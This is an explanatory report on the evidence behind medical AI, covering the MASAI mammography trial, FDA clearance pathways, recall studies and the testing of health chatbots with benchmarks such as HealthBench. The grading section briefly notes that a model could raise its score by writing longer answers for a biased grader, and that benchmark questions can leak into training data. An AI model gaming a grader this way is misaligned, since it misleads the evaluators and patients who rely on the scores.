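The trial would have shown a reduction only if the upper limit had been below 1.00. The p-value for the difference was 0.41, so if the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time.

Many reports nevertheless presented the difference as an effect of the software. Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, wrote that AI-supported mammography reduces interval cancer diagnoses by 12%. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced 12% fewer interval cancers, which is correct for the women in the trial but easy to read as a forecast. A Barcelona radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) called the 12% a clinically relevant improvement. Gommers and colleagues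 were more careful, acknowledging that the study "was not powered to show superiority" in a passage quoted by Hall (2026) in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact in Reducing*. If the true reduction is 12%, a trial would need more than a million women to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it.

The interval cancers in the AI group also looked less dangerous. Fewer were invasive (75 against 89), fewer were larger than 2 centimetres (38 against 48), and fewer belonged to the subtypes with a poorer outlook (43 against 59). It is encouraging that all three differences favour the AI group, but the groups of cancers overlap, so the differences aren't independent evidence. By the formula above, even the largest difference, in the poorer-outlook subtypes, gives a ratio with a confidence interval of about 0.49 to 1.08, which includes 1 (no difference).

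### Detection and workload

The stronger evidence of benefit comes from the cancers that radiologists found at screening. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported these for the whole trial in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, a year before the interval cancer results were reported.

| Measure | AI-supported reading | Double reading | Publication |
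|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) | Hernström and colleagues |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 | Hernström and colleagues |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 | Hernström and colleagues |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 | Hernström and colleagues |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% | Gommers and colleagues |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% | Gommers and colleagues |

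Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) with almost the same number of false alarms. Older computer-aided detection never achieved this result in routine practice. The result was partly due to the radiologists, who rejected many of the software's warnings and recalled only 39% of the women whose exams it had placed in the riskiest 1%.

The 44% cut in reading work refers to the number of readings, and the investigators did not measure the time saved. For the first 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues estimated that the cut would save 4.6 months of one radiologist's work at 50 exams an hour. A health service would have to weigh this saving against the price of the software, and the cost-effectiveness analysis is still to come.

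The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but most of it came from the rise in detection. Sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, which was 338 / 420 in the AI group and 262 / 355 in the control group. With 93 interval cancers, as in the control group, the AI group's sensitivity would still have been 78%. The gain in sensitivity is therefore only as valuable as finding the 76 extra cancers at screening.

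### Overdiagnosis

Some of those 76 women may be worse off because of overdiagnosis, which means finding a real cancer that would never have caused symptoms or death in the patient's lifetime. The biopsy result is correct, so the case counts as a true positive, but the woman has surgery and perhaps radiotherapy that she did not need. Doctors cannot tell which patients were overdiagnosed, and researchers can estimate how often it happens only by comparing groups.

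By the end of the two-year follow-up, the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and 11 fewer interval cancers, so 65 more women had a diagnosis. Random assignment should have made the underlying number of cancers about equal in the two groups. Chance may explain some of the difference. The rest must be cancers that double reading would have found at a later screening, or that would never have been diagnosed.

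The AI group had 68 non-invasive (in situ) cancers, against 45 in the control group. Hernström and colleagues find it reassuring that low-grade ductal carcinoma in situ, the kind most likely to be harmless, did not increase, with three cases in each group. Intermediate-grade cases rose from 20 to 29 and high-grade cases from 20 to 32. Of the 53 extra invasive cancers in the AI group, 33 were grade I, the least aggressive grade, but the AI group also had 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive subtype, against 6 in the control group.

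Lång told Allegretto that the team plans to study the next round of screening, which should be more informative. If radiologists with AI mostly found cancers early, fewer will be left to find in that group, and the two groups' totals will converge. If the AI group's total stays higher, overdiagnosis becomes the more likely explanation.

### One reading unit and one software version

Sixteen radiologists at one hospital unit in Malmö read all the mammograms, and 14 of them had more than five years' experience. All the images came from one model of X-ray machine, and the investigators did not record race or ethnicity. A clinic with less experienced readers might get worse results, particularly from single reading, which the trial allowed only for radiologists with more than two years in breast imaging.

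Reading habits also vary between countries. Swedish radiologists recalled about 2% of women. In the 2015 American study of computer-aided detection, specificity was about 91%, so false alarms were several times as common as in MASAI. American clinics also normally use one reader per mammogram, so there is no second reading for a tool to replace.

The trial tested only version 1.7.0, and the FDA had cleared version 2.1.0 by the time the main result appeared. Lång and colleagues foresaw this problem and are keeping the mammograms so that they can run newer versions on them. These reruns will show whether a new version still gives high scores to the women who turned out to have cancer, but not how radiologists would have responded to different scores, so they amount to a standalone test on unusually good data.

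Even an unchanged version of a tool may need adjusting when it is used in a new setting. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography software on 115,973 past exams from Britain's National Health Service, then ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect care. The new exams differed enough from the old ones that the threshold had to be recalibrated. In MASAI the threshold determined which women had a second reader, so a similar difference in exams elsewhere could change both the workload and the number of missed cancers.

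### Why the results came out in stages

The investigators published the safety and workload analysis in August 2023, the full detection results in February 2025 and the interval cancer results in January 2026.

The safety analysis had a stopping rule under which the investigators could halt the trial if the AI group's detection rate was as low as 3 cancers per 1,000 women, their worst case. Radiologists in the region normally found about 5 per 1,000. The investigators calculated that they needed 80,000 women to rule out the worst case. They reached that number in the summer of 2022 and had a preliminary result a week later. The rate in the AI group was 6.1 per 1,000, with a lower confidence limit of 5.4, so the trial continued. Apart from Lång, the participating radiologists did not learn the result until enrolment had ended, so it could not influence their readings.

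This order works well for a narrow tool because the investigators knew the main danger beforehand. If one reader was not enough, screening would find cancer in fewer women, and the investigators could see that within weeks of the mammograms. They could therefore protect the women in the trial by monitoring a single number while the slower evidence accumulated. The second stage established what kinds of cancer the extra cases were, and the third had to wait two years for the interval cancers to appear.

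The disadvantage is that people can mistake early results for final ones. A good detection rate justified continuing the trial but did not establish whether women benefited.

### The German study

A much larger study in Germany, with a weaker design, reached similar detection results. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) compared 260,739 women screened with software from the German company Vara and 201,079 screened without it. Two radiologists read every exam in both groups. The software tagged some exams as normal and raised an alert if a radiologist was about to pass an exam it had rated highly suspicious.

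Radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each exam, so the women were not randomly assigned. Some radiologists used it to read the exams tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, which concentrated cancers in the group without AI. The researchers had to abandon their original analysis and use a statistical correction that gave the most weight to exams where radiologists were about equally likely to use the AI viewer or not.

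| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected, uncorrected | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers detected, corrected | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, uncorrected | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, corrected | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The correction more than doubled the gain in detection and changed the recall result from a clear increase to a slight reduction. Eisemann and colleagues checked the correction in several ways and got consistent results, so it may well be right. But their conclusion depends on a statistical model in a way that MASAI's does not.

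The alerts provide some evidence that doesn't depend on the correction. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts on exams they had judged unsuspicious, changed their minds about 1,077, and found cancer in 204 of those women. The other radiologist might have caught some of these cancers, so Eisemann and colleagues go too far when they write that they would otherwise have been missed.

Overdiagnosis is a bigger worry here than in MASAI. After correction, there was one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women, of which in situ cancers accounted for 0.6, and the increase in invasive cancers could be due to chance. Eisemann and colleagues did not yet have results for interval cancers but still called for urgent efforts to promote widespread adoption.

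The German study was more varied than MASAI, with 119 radiologists, 12 sites and machines from five manufacturers. Vara updated the product ten times and the underlying AI models three times during the study, so the result is an average over several versions. This resembles ordinary use, but it makes it harder to tell which version was responsible for the result.

*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection in Denmark's national programme rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screens with AI, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. These figures compare periods before and after AI was introduced, so other differences between the periods may have contributed.

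### Trials in Britain and the United States

Two randomised trials should show how far MASAI's results apply elsewhere. In the British one, EDITH, the investigators plan to enrol 660,000 women at about 30 centres from May 2026 to November 2028, according to its registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast* (2025). They randomise whole clinic days among three arrangements: ordinary double reading, AI in place of the second reader, and AI that assigns each exam to one or two readers, as in MASAI. Each centre uses one AI product, chosen at random from those approved for the trial, so the results will not depend on a single company's software.

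EDITH's investigators want to know whether AI finds at least one more cancer per 1,000 women, a figure they took from MASAI. After consulting patient representatives, they set a non-inferiority margin of two extra recalls per 1,000 women. As in the Swedish trial, they measure detection first and interval cancers later, but they follow women for three years because screening is less frequent in Britain than in Sweden.

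The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute is funding the American trial, PRISM, with $16 million, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA to lead $16 million national study on artificial intelligence in breast*. The trial tests Transpara in five states, according to AuntMinnie's *ScreenPoint’s AI software to be tested in $16M trial*. A trial listing from Veeva gives an expected enrolment of 400,000 patients. An automated system randomises each exam within minutes of the images being taken, and the radiologist doesn't learn whether AI is available until opening the exam. Nobody can add AI to an exam assigned to the group without it, which prevents the kind of selection that troubled the German researchers.

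### What made the trial possible

MASAI was unusually large, but its design was simple because Transpara does one task on one kind of input. Every exam in the AI group went through the same steps, so all 53,000 women contributed evidence on the same question. If the software had also advised on treatment or answered women's questions, the investigators would have needed a separate outcome, and probably a separate trial, for each function.

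The investigators used the same version of the tool throughout the 20 months of enrolment, so the result applies to an identifiable product. Because there was already an established standard of care, they had a fair comparison. They used its usual detection rate to set the stopping rule and its usual interval cancer rate to calculate how many women they needed.

They also depended on Sweden's cancer registry. Women with interval cancers may go to any clinic, months after their screening visit, and have no reason to connect that visit with a trial. The investigators could find these women by linking the trial's records to the registry, without contacting all 105,934 participants again.

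## How much evidence cleared narrow tools have in practice

Few narrow tools have evidence like that from the MASAI trial. Transpara and IDx-DR were well tested, but most AI devices reached the US market with much less evidence.

*Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) analyses the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices, which held 1,614 authorisations in October 2026. Of these, 1,553 (96.2%) were 510(k) clearances, which rest on substantial equivalence to an earlier device. Another 40 came through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. Yearly authorisations rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025. Alshahrani estimates that the list covers only about 1,195 distinct devices, because each new version of a product can add an entry.

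The list also covers more than the kind of narrow tools in the earlier examples. About a quarter of the entries are scanners and other imaging machines, in which AI may reduce noise or help position the patient. Nobody would expect a noise filter to be tested in a trial that measures deaths, so a low share of devices with such trials is less alarming than it first appears.

### How a chain of equivalence carries a gap forward

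In February 2018 the FDA granted a De Novo request for ContaCT, software from the company Viz.ai that looks for a blocked large artery in brain scans and alerts the stroke team. According to Innolitics' *DEN170073*, the evidence was a test on 300 stored scans, half of them with a blockage. Sensitivity was 87.8% and specificity 89.6%. In 44 cases that the software correctly flagged, the alert went out after about 7 minutes on average, compared with 59 minutes under usual care. This is good evidence that the software speeds up alerts, and stroke patients do better with early treatment, but the test did not measure whether patients recovered better.

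The De Novo grant created a product category for software that sorts scans by urgency and notifies doctors, and makers have since obtained 85 more clearances in it. A later maker can compare its product's accuracy and speed with those of an earlier product, without ever having to show that faster alerts reduce disability. If nobody showed this for the first product, the comparison is not evidence of it for later ones.

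Performance could also decline from one product to the next. Suppose each new product's sensitivity is 2 percentage points below its predicate's, and the FDA accepts each difference as too small to matter. If the first product has a sensitivity of 88%, the fifth would have a sensitivity of 80%. The FDA can prevent this by setting requirements for the whole category, as it did after IDx-DR, so later products can inherit good testing standards as well as gaps.

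Most chains of predicates do not start with a new AI device that the FDA examined in its own right. Only 181 of the 1,553 clearances are in categories created by a De Novo grant on the AI list. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) traced the main predicates of devices cleared in 2024. Of the 141 different predicates, 137 had themselves come through 510(k) and 50 did not use machine learning. The figure of 50 may be somewhat high, because the study counted a predicate as machine learning only if it was on the FDA's list, which is incomplete. A predicate without machine learning can show that a product's purpose is familiar, but its record contains nothing about how a trained model fails on patients unlike those in its training data.

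A predicate may also have had problems. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, a case study of a surgical robot, cites an estimate that about 4.3% of devices name a recalled predicate. The estimate is not specific to AI, and a maker may have fixed the fault before anyone used the device as a predicate. The study also makes a broader criticism: equivalence shows only that a new device is about as safe and effective as the old one, so if the old one does not work, equivalence is not evidence that the new one does.

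Alshahrani points out that heavy use of 510(k) does not in itself indicate weak oversight, because it is the standard route for moderate-risk devices of every kind. Makers may also submit far more than a comparison with an existing device. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* lists clinical studies, laboratory tests, software tests and cybersecurity documents that an application may include. Researchers have to look at what makers actually did to judge how much evidence the route produces.

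### Trials and test data in the public record

*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) covers every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. The researchers used software to collect trial registration numbers from the FDA's public summaries, then looked up each trial in ClinicalTrials.gov and searched for papers reporting its results. They also ran a separate automated search of the medical literature, combining device and company names with terms such as "mortality" and "readmission".

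Of the 1,357 devices, 34 (2.5%) were linked to a registered trial. Twelve of the trials had posted results, and 12 had a published paper. The main outcome was accuracy or another indirect measure in 28 of the 34 trials, and a process measure such as workflow in three. Only the other three had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or quality of life. Companies sponsored 32 of the trials, and nine trials had fewer than 100 participants.

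The title overstates what the method can show. The FDA's summary describes the evidence at the time of clearance, so it cannot include a trial that begins later, and it may not include one that university researchers run abroad. The search could easily miss a trial such as MASAI. Abulibdeh and colleagues linked only three of 1,059 radiology devices to a trial, which seems very low for the specialty with the most products. They acknowledge that they may have missed links and unpublished company studies.

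In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) read the summaries for 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. They found 12 randomised studies and 41 other prospective ones, in which researchers collect data from new patients according to a plan. That total of 53 is higher than the 34 registered trials found for a larger set of devices. But 193 studies were retrospective, and the summaries did not give the design of another 259.

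*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found similar results in the summaries of an older set of 691 devices, which the FDA had cleared by July 2023.

| Information in the public summary | Devices out of 691 |
|---|---|
| Study design | 368 (53.3%) |
| Sample size | 323 (46.7%) |
| Sensitivity | 166 (24.0%) |
| Results of a safety assessment | 195 (28.2%) |
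| A randomised trial | 6 (0.9%) |
| Patient outcomes | 3 (0.4%) |

The median sample size was 300 among summaries that gave one. If half of those people had the disease, a sensitivity of 90% would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Makers reported sensitivity for 24% of devices, but this understates how often they reported it where it was relevant, because some devices, such as noise filters, don't give a diagnosis.

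Lin and colleagues also searched by hand for published research and found at least one peer-reviewed paper on performance for each of 272 devices, or 39%. Many devices therefore have accuracy studies, but evidence about patients' health is rare by any of these counts. Even if ten times as many devices had patient-outcome evidence as the three that Abulibdeh and colleagues found, they would make up only about 2% of the total.

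### What the FDA saw and the public did not

The FDA may have more evidence than its public summaries contain. Carey reports in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* that the agency publishes "releasable information" and omits most of what companies submit. The agency says in AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices* that listed devices have had "a focused review of the devices' overall safety and effectiveness", which included checking whether the studies were diverse enough for the device's intended use.

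A missing sample size may thus mean only that a company kept it confidential, but this defence works for only some of the 903 devices. For 218 of them, nearly a quarter, the summary stated that the maker had done no clinical study, and for another 180 it did not specify whether there had been one. Even when a study exists, a hospital that cannot see it cannot use it to judge whether the tool will work on its own patients.

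### Are devices without clinical studies recalled more often?

If missing evidence matters, devices without it might be recalled more often. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed the same 903 devices from authorisation until a recall or the end of August 2024. Makers recalled 43 of them.

| Group | Devices | Recalled |
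|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No clinical study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Not stated | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Software only | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

Makers recalled devices without a clinical study three times as often as devices with one. The 95% confidence interval for that ratio is roughly 1.5 to 6.1, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Hardware faults are a more plausible one. Lin and colleagues list recalls for low battery life, a cracked probe handle and scanner grease that left spots on images, and a clinical study of the software would not have prevented any of these.

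Suppose recalls depended only on whether a device had hardware. By a rough calculation from the table, about 57% of the devices without a clinical study would then need to have hardware to produce the observed rates, compared with about 5% of those with one. A split that extreme seems unlikely, so hardware probably explains only part of the gap.

The association became much weaker when Ren and colleagues used a statistical model to adjust for hardware, medical specialty and many other factors. Devices with no information about a clinical study had a recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with a study, and the 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) was 0.84 to 3.52. For a typical radiology device with hardware and no reported safety problems, the estimated risk of recall within a year was 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without one, and the intervals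 overlapped almost entirely. Ren and colleagues counted a factor as raising the risk if the model gave at least an 80% probability that it did, which is a fairly loose standard.

The adjusted figure may also be too low. The model pulls weak associations towards zero to avoid false findings, because there are many factors and only 43 recalls. It also adjusts for safety problems that users and makers reported after release. If poor testing leads to such problems and they lead to recalls, this adjustment hides part of the effect of poor testing.

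*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found a stronger association. Lee and colleagues matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall database and found that makers had recalled 60. The odds of recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). About 43% of recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all 510(k) devices. The analysis adjusted for specialty, year of clearance and whether the maker was publicly traded, but not for hardware. It covered largely the same devices as Ren and colleagues' analysis, so the two do not independently confirm each other.

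Recalls are a poor measure of diagnostic quality. A cracked handle is obvious, but software that misses too many cancers may never be recalled, because no single clinic sees enough missed cancers to notice. Hundreds of hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model before outside researchers measured how many sepsis cases it missed.

### The case for lighter evidence

Defenders of the present system can argue that evidence should be proportionate to risk, a principle that *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* endorses. ContaCT does not make the primary diagnosis or remove any scan from the radiologist's queue. If it misses a blockage, the patient should still get the usual care, without the early alert. A randomised trial of every such product would be expensive and might delay useful software.

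Many of these tools are treated as moderate in risk mainly because an expert reviews the case, which protects patients only if the expert keeps working as if the software were not there. With older mammography software, radiologists seem to have taken a missing mark as reassurance, and a missing stroke alert could have the same effect. Yet makers often have not tested expert review, and for the 218 devices with no clinical study, no one has reported how experts perform with the tool. Most radiologists had adopted computer-aided detection before large studies showed that it did not help.

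Cost is a harder objection to answer. The PRISM trial has $16 million in funding, and 325 of the 559 manufacturers on the FDA's list have only one authorisation. A small company could not pay for such a trial. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that it also has little reason to try, because investors reward clearance and insurers may pay for a cleared device even without outcome data. Publicly funded trials that test several companies' products together, as EDITH does, would spread the cost.

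Companies also improve their software so quickly that a trial may test an obsolete version. MASAI took almost five years from the first participant to the main result. But substantial equivalence is already based on the assumption that evidence about an old version applies to a sufficiently similar new one, so a trial of version 1 should also be informative about a version 2 that was cleared by comparison with it. A maker that relies on this similarity for clearance can't consistently deny it when asked for a trial.

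Critics differ on what to require instead. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose tests on varied stored data before clearance, a prospective study of at least 500 people around the time of clearance, and an outcome trial of at least 2,000 people afterwards. Fixed sample sizes don't suit every tool. Among 2,000 women screened as in MASAI's control group, only three or four would have an interval cancer, so a trial of that size could not show whether a mammography tool changed the rate of these cancers. An outcome trial of a noise filter, by contrast, would waste money.

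Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the maker produces confirmatory data. This seems better for tools that influence diagnosis, since the FDA could match the study to the question while patients got early access. It would work only if the agency were willing to withdraw a product that hospitals depended on.

### What health bodies, insurers and hospitals ask for

Clearance lets a company sell a device, but buyers still have to decide whether it is worth the money. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service on this. NICE's *diagnostics assessment report* on AI software for stroke covers the same kind of task that ContaCT performs. The assessors reviewed 22 studies and judged their risk of bias. They then modelled outcomes for patients with a suspected blockage, comparing usual care with care in which doctors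 used the software to help decide whether to remove the clot.

The model estimated average costs and quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in full health as one and a year with disability as less. This kind of analysis addresses the gap in ContaCT's original evidence because it has to connect the scan result to treatment and later disability. But it cannot fill the gap by itself, because where studies report only accuracy or speed, the modellers have to assume how much patients benefit, and the software's estimated value depends on those assumptions.

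Insurers can also refuse to pay. In January 2026 the US Medicare contractor NGS opened public comments on a policy of not covering AI for brain MRI scans, according to AuntMinnie's *Image Processing*. By contrast, Medicare raised its payments for computer-aided detection years before those large studies. The prospect of a refusal gives a company a strong financial reason to run an outcome trial, which it largely lacks if it expects insurers to pay as soon as the FDA clears its product.

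A hospital can test a tool on its own patients, though it has less money for research than a national health body. Before buying, it can ask whether the maker's study used the version now on sale, the same kind of scanner as the hospital's, and readers about as experienced as its own. It can then run the software silently for a few months, as the Massachusetts hospitals did with Epic's second sepsis model, and compare the results with what doctors eventually found. This could reveal a badly chosen threshold or an unmanageable number of false alarms before the software affected anyone's care, but it would not show whether patients benefit.

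## Testing a general-purpose model before anyone relies on it

A hospital that runs a sepsis model for a few months without showing clinicians its scores will see most of the kinds of patient the model is going to score. A similar trial of a chatbot would cover only the questions people happened to ask in those months. Testers of a general-purpose model therefore have to choose which requests to try and judge how far the results apply to other requests.

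### The coverage problem

Two patients with the same chest pain may describe it with different words and levels of detail, and one may forget to mention a blood thinner. *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* (Craven, 2026) reports that Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard consider it infeasible to evaluate every possible interaction before approval. The FDA similarly doubts that methods for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" suit generative devices, according to its August 2026 discussion paper, quoted in Digital Health Insights.

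The same request can also produce different answers, because most language models choose their words partly at random. If a model gives dangerous advice in 5% of its answers to a question, a tester who asks once will probably miss it. The tester would have to ask 59 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The number of possible conversations grows quickly with each turn. If a user has five plausible replies at each turn, ten turns allow nearly 10 million different paths. The task can also change during a conversation, such as when a user first asks for an explanation of a discharge letter and later asks whether to stop taking the new tablets. A test of how well the model explains letters would not cover that more dangerous question.

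### The rule of three

Testers who can't try everything have to sample. Suppose a tester draws n requests at random, doctors check the answers, and they find no serious error. The true error rate may still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of n clean answers in a row is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n.

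Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table adds the time a doctor would need to check the answers at five minutes each.

| Cases with no serious error | Upper bound on the error rate | Checking time |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 250 hours |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 2,500 hours |

A single serious error among the 300 would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

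Even the last row may not be strict enough for a consumer product. If each of the 300 million people who ask ChatGPT about health every week asked one question, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 30,000 serious errors a week.

The bound also holds only for requests like those in the sample. If 1% of the 30,000 requests concerned emergencies, the tester has seen only 300 emergencies, and the bound for them is 1 in 100. If no requests came from pregnant women, the test provides no bound for them. A tester who asks 30 questions 1,000 times each also gets 30,000 answers, but learns very little about how the model would answer any other question.

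The same formula applies to narrow tools, but their makers can usually sample from the population that will use the product. IDx could recruit people with diabetes at ordinary clinics because its product would be used on similar patients in similar clinics. The maker of a chatbot can sample last month's conversations, but people may use it differently once they trust it more.

Testers can also search for failures by writing questions they expect the model to get wrong. This finds faults much faster than random sampling, but it gives no error rate, because nobody knows how often ordinary users ask such questions.

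### From exam questions to HealthBench

Most comparisons of models use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or cases with a scoring rule. The early medical benchmarks consisted of exam questions. MedQA, for example, has 1,273 test questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. For each question, the model reads a short case and picks one of the listed answers. Its score is the share of questions it answers correctly.

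Exam questions are easy to score and have an agreed answer, but they leave out much of what makes medicine difficult. The question writer has already collected the relevant facts, removed most of the irrelevant ones and put the correct diagnosis among the answer options, while a patient who writes to a chatbot has done none of this.

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, is closer to the way people use chatbots. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of medical language models, describes it as a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI developed with 262 physicians across 60 countries. The model under test writes the next reply in each conversation. Physicians wrote criteria for what that reply should and should not contain, each worth positive or negative points. A second language model grades the reply by deciding which criteria it meets.

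An imaginary case shows how the scoring works. A user writes that her father's face began to droop an hour ago and that his speech is slurred, and asks whether this can wait until the family doctor opens. The model replies, in plain language, that she should call an ambulance at once because stroke treatment works best early. It also says that he should take an aspirin while they wait, which is bad advice because the stroke may be caused by bleeding.

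| Criterion | Points | Does the reply meet it? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call emergency services now | +10 | Yes | 10 |
| Explains that treatment is most effective early | +6 | Yes | 6 |
| Asks the user to note when the symptoms began | +5 | No | 0 |
| Uses plain language | +3 | Yes | 3 |
| Recommends aspirin before a brain scan | −8 | Yes | −8 |

The score is the total earned divided by the highest possible total, which is 11 / 24, or about 46%. Without the advice about aspirin, it would have been 79%.

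The deduction improves on the rubric in the GPT-4 trial with 92 physicians, which took off no points for wrong decisions. But the score still combines very different kinds of error. A reply that never told the user to call an ambulance, but met the other three positive criteria and didn't mention aspirin, would score 14 / 24, or 58%. It would score higher than the first reply, although it might leave the father at home with a stroke. Anyone using a benchmark to judge safety needs separate results for the critical criteria.

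### Why a high score can mislead

Published scores have risen quickly.

| Benchmark | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 68% (Google's Med-PaLM, 2022) | 96% (OpenAI's o1-preview, 2024) |
| HealthBench | 32% (OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model) | 60% (OpenAI's o3, 2025) |
| HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations | 32% (o3, 2025) | 46% (OpenAI's GPT-5, August 2025) |

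All of these models are now old, and current ones probably score higher. The gains are evidence of progress, but several problems limit what we can conclude from them about safety.

One problem is contamination, where test questions have leaked into the training data. Developers train language models on vast amounts of text from the internet, where many benchmarks are public. A model that gets 70% of new questions right will score about 76% on a 1,000-question test if it has memorised 200 of the answers. Makers of narrow tools have to avoid a similar overlap between training and test patients, but contamination is harder to detect in a general-purpose model because the company building a medical product often doesn't know what the model's developer used for training. A tester can reword the questions and see whether the score falls, or use unpublished questions. According to WSGR, the FDA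 asks whether independent organisations could keep secret test sets for this purpose, though outsiders could not then check the questions for mistakes.

Benchmarks also become saturated, meaning the best models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. A model that scores 96% on MedQA gets about 51 questions wrong, and the margin of error is about one percentage point either way. Some of those 51 may be errors in the answer key. A hospital therefore can't use a saturated benchmark to choose between two good models, though it may still identify a bad one.

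An average can also hide unreliable answers. In HealthBench, OpenAI had models answer the same question several times and looked at the worst attempt. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that performance fell by a third on this measure. It also reports that models remained unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing context, even though frontier models had doubled their average scores within a year. A patient gets one answer, so the worst of several attempts matters more for safety than the average.

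The weakest part of the evidence is the inference from benchmark results to how people use the product. HealthBench scores a model's reply to a prewritten conversation, so it does not test whether a user would understand the advice or follow it. Trials with real users have found large gaps between how well a model answers alone and how well people do with its help.

### When a model does the grading

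Physicians would need months to grade each new model on 5,000 conversations with several criteria per conversation. A grader model can do it within hours, but its errors affect the result.

OpenAI compared its HealthBench grader, GPT-4.1, with physicians and found that it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. This is good enough for comparing average scores, since random mistakes tend to cancel out over thousands of conversations, but averaging does not remove consistent bias. If a grader gives long answers higher scores, for example, a model can raise its score by writing more. A grader from the same company as the model may also make the same errors about a drug and mark a wrong answer as correct.

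Rare and serious errors are a harder test for a grader. Suppose 30 of 30,000 answers contain a serious error. A grader that catches 90% of these errors and wrongly flags 1% of the good answers would flag about 327 answers in all. Physicians could check those in a few days, which is far less work than reading all 30,000, but the grader would miss three of the serious errors.

The rule of three must also account for errors the grader misses. If the grader catches a share s of serious errors and finds none in n answers, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3 / (n × s). If the grader misses half of the serious errors, finding none in 30,000 answers gives a bound of 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. The tester therefore has to measure s. If s is near 90%, estimating it to within 5 percentage points takes about 138 answers with known serious errors, the same as the number of cancers needed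 for a similar estimate in mammography.

The FDA seems willing to accept AI graders under certain conditions. Innolitics, which sells testing services to device makers and has long campaigned for AI graders, reports that the agency wants any judge of the answers, including a language model, to be independent of both the product's maker and the developer of the underlying model. A product built on an OpenAI model could not meet that condition with an OpenAI grader. Innolitics argues that physicians could label 1,000 of 10,000 reports and a model that has learned from those labels could judge the rest. That would save a lot of work, provided that the 1,000 include enough serious errors to show how many the grader misses.

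### Emergency records from a Boston hospital

Researchers can avoid some of the problems with benchmarks by using real patients' records. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues did this in a study that *Science* published in April 2026. They tested o1, a 2024 "reasoning" model from OpenAI that works through a problem at length before it answers. They used several sets of written cases and the records of 76 patients from a Boston hospital's emergency department.

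The model and two experienced physicians received the same text from each patient's record at three points: on arrival, after the first examination by a doctor, and on admission. They listed possible diagnoses each time. Other physicians, who did not know which lists came from the model, judged whether each list contained the correct diagnosis or something very close to it.

| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician A | Physician B |
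|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 67% | 55% | 50% |
| Admission | 82% | 79% | 70% |

These were ordinary emergency records, with the gaps and clutter that exam writers remove. The model did best relative to the physicians when patients first arrived and the record held the least information. This makes the study much stronger evidence of diagnostic ability than an exam score, and newer models would probably do better.

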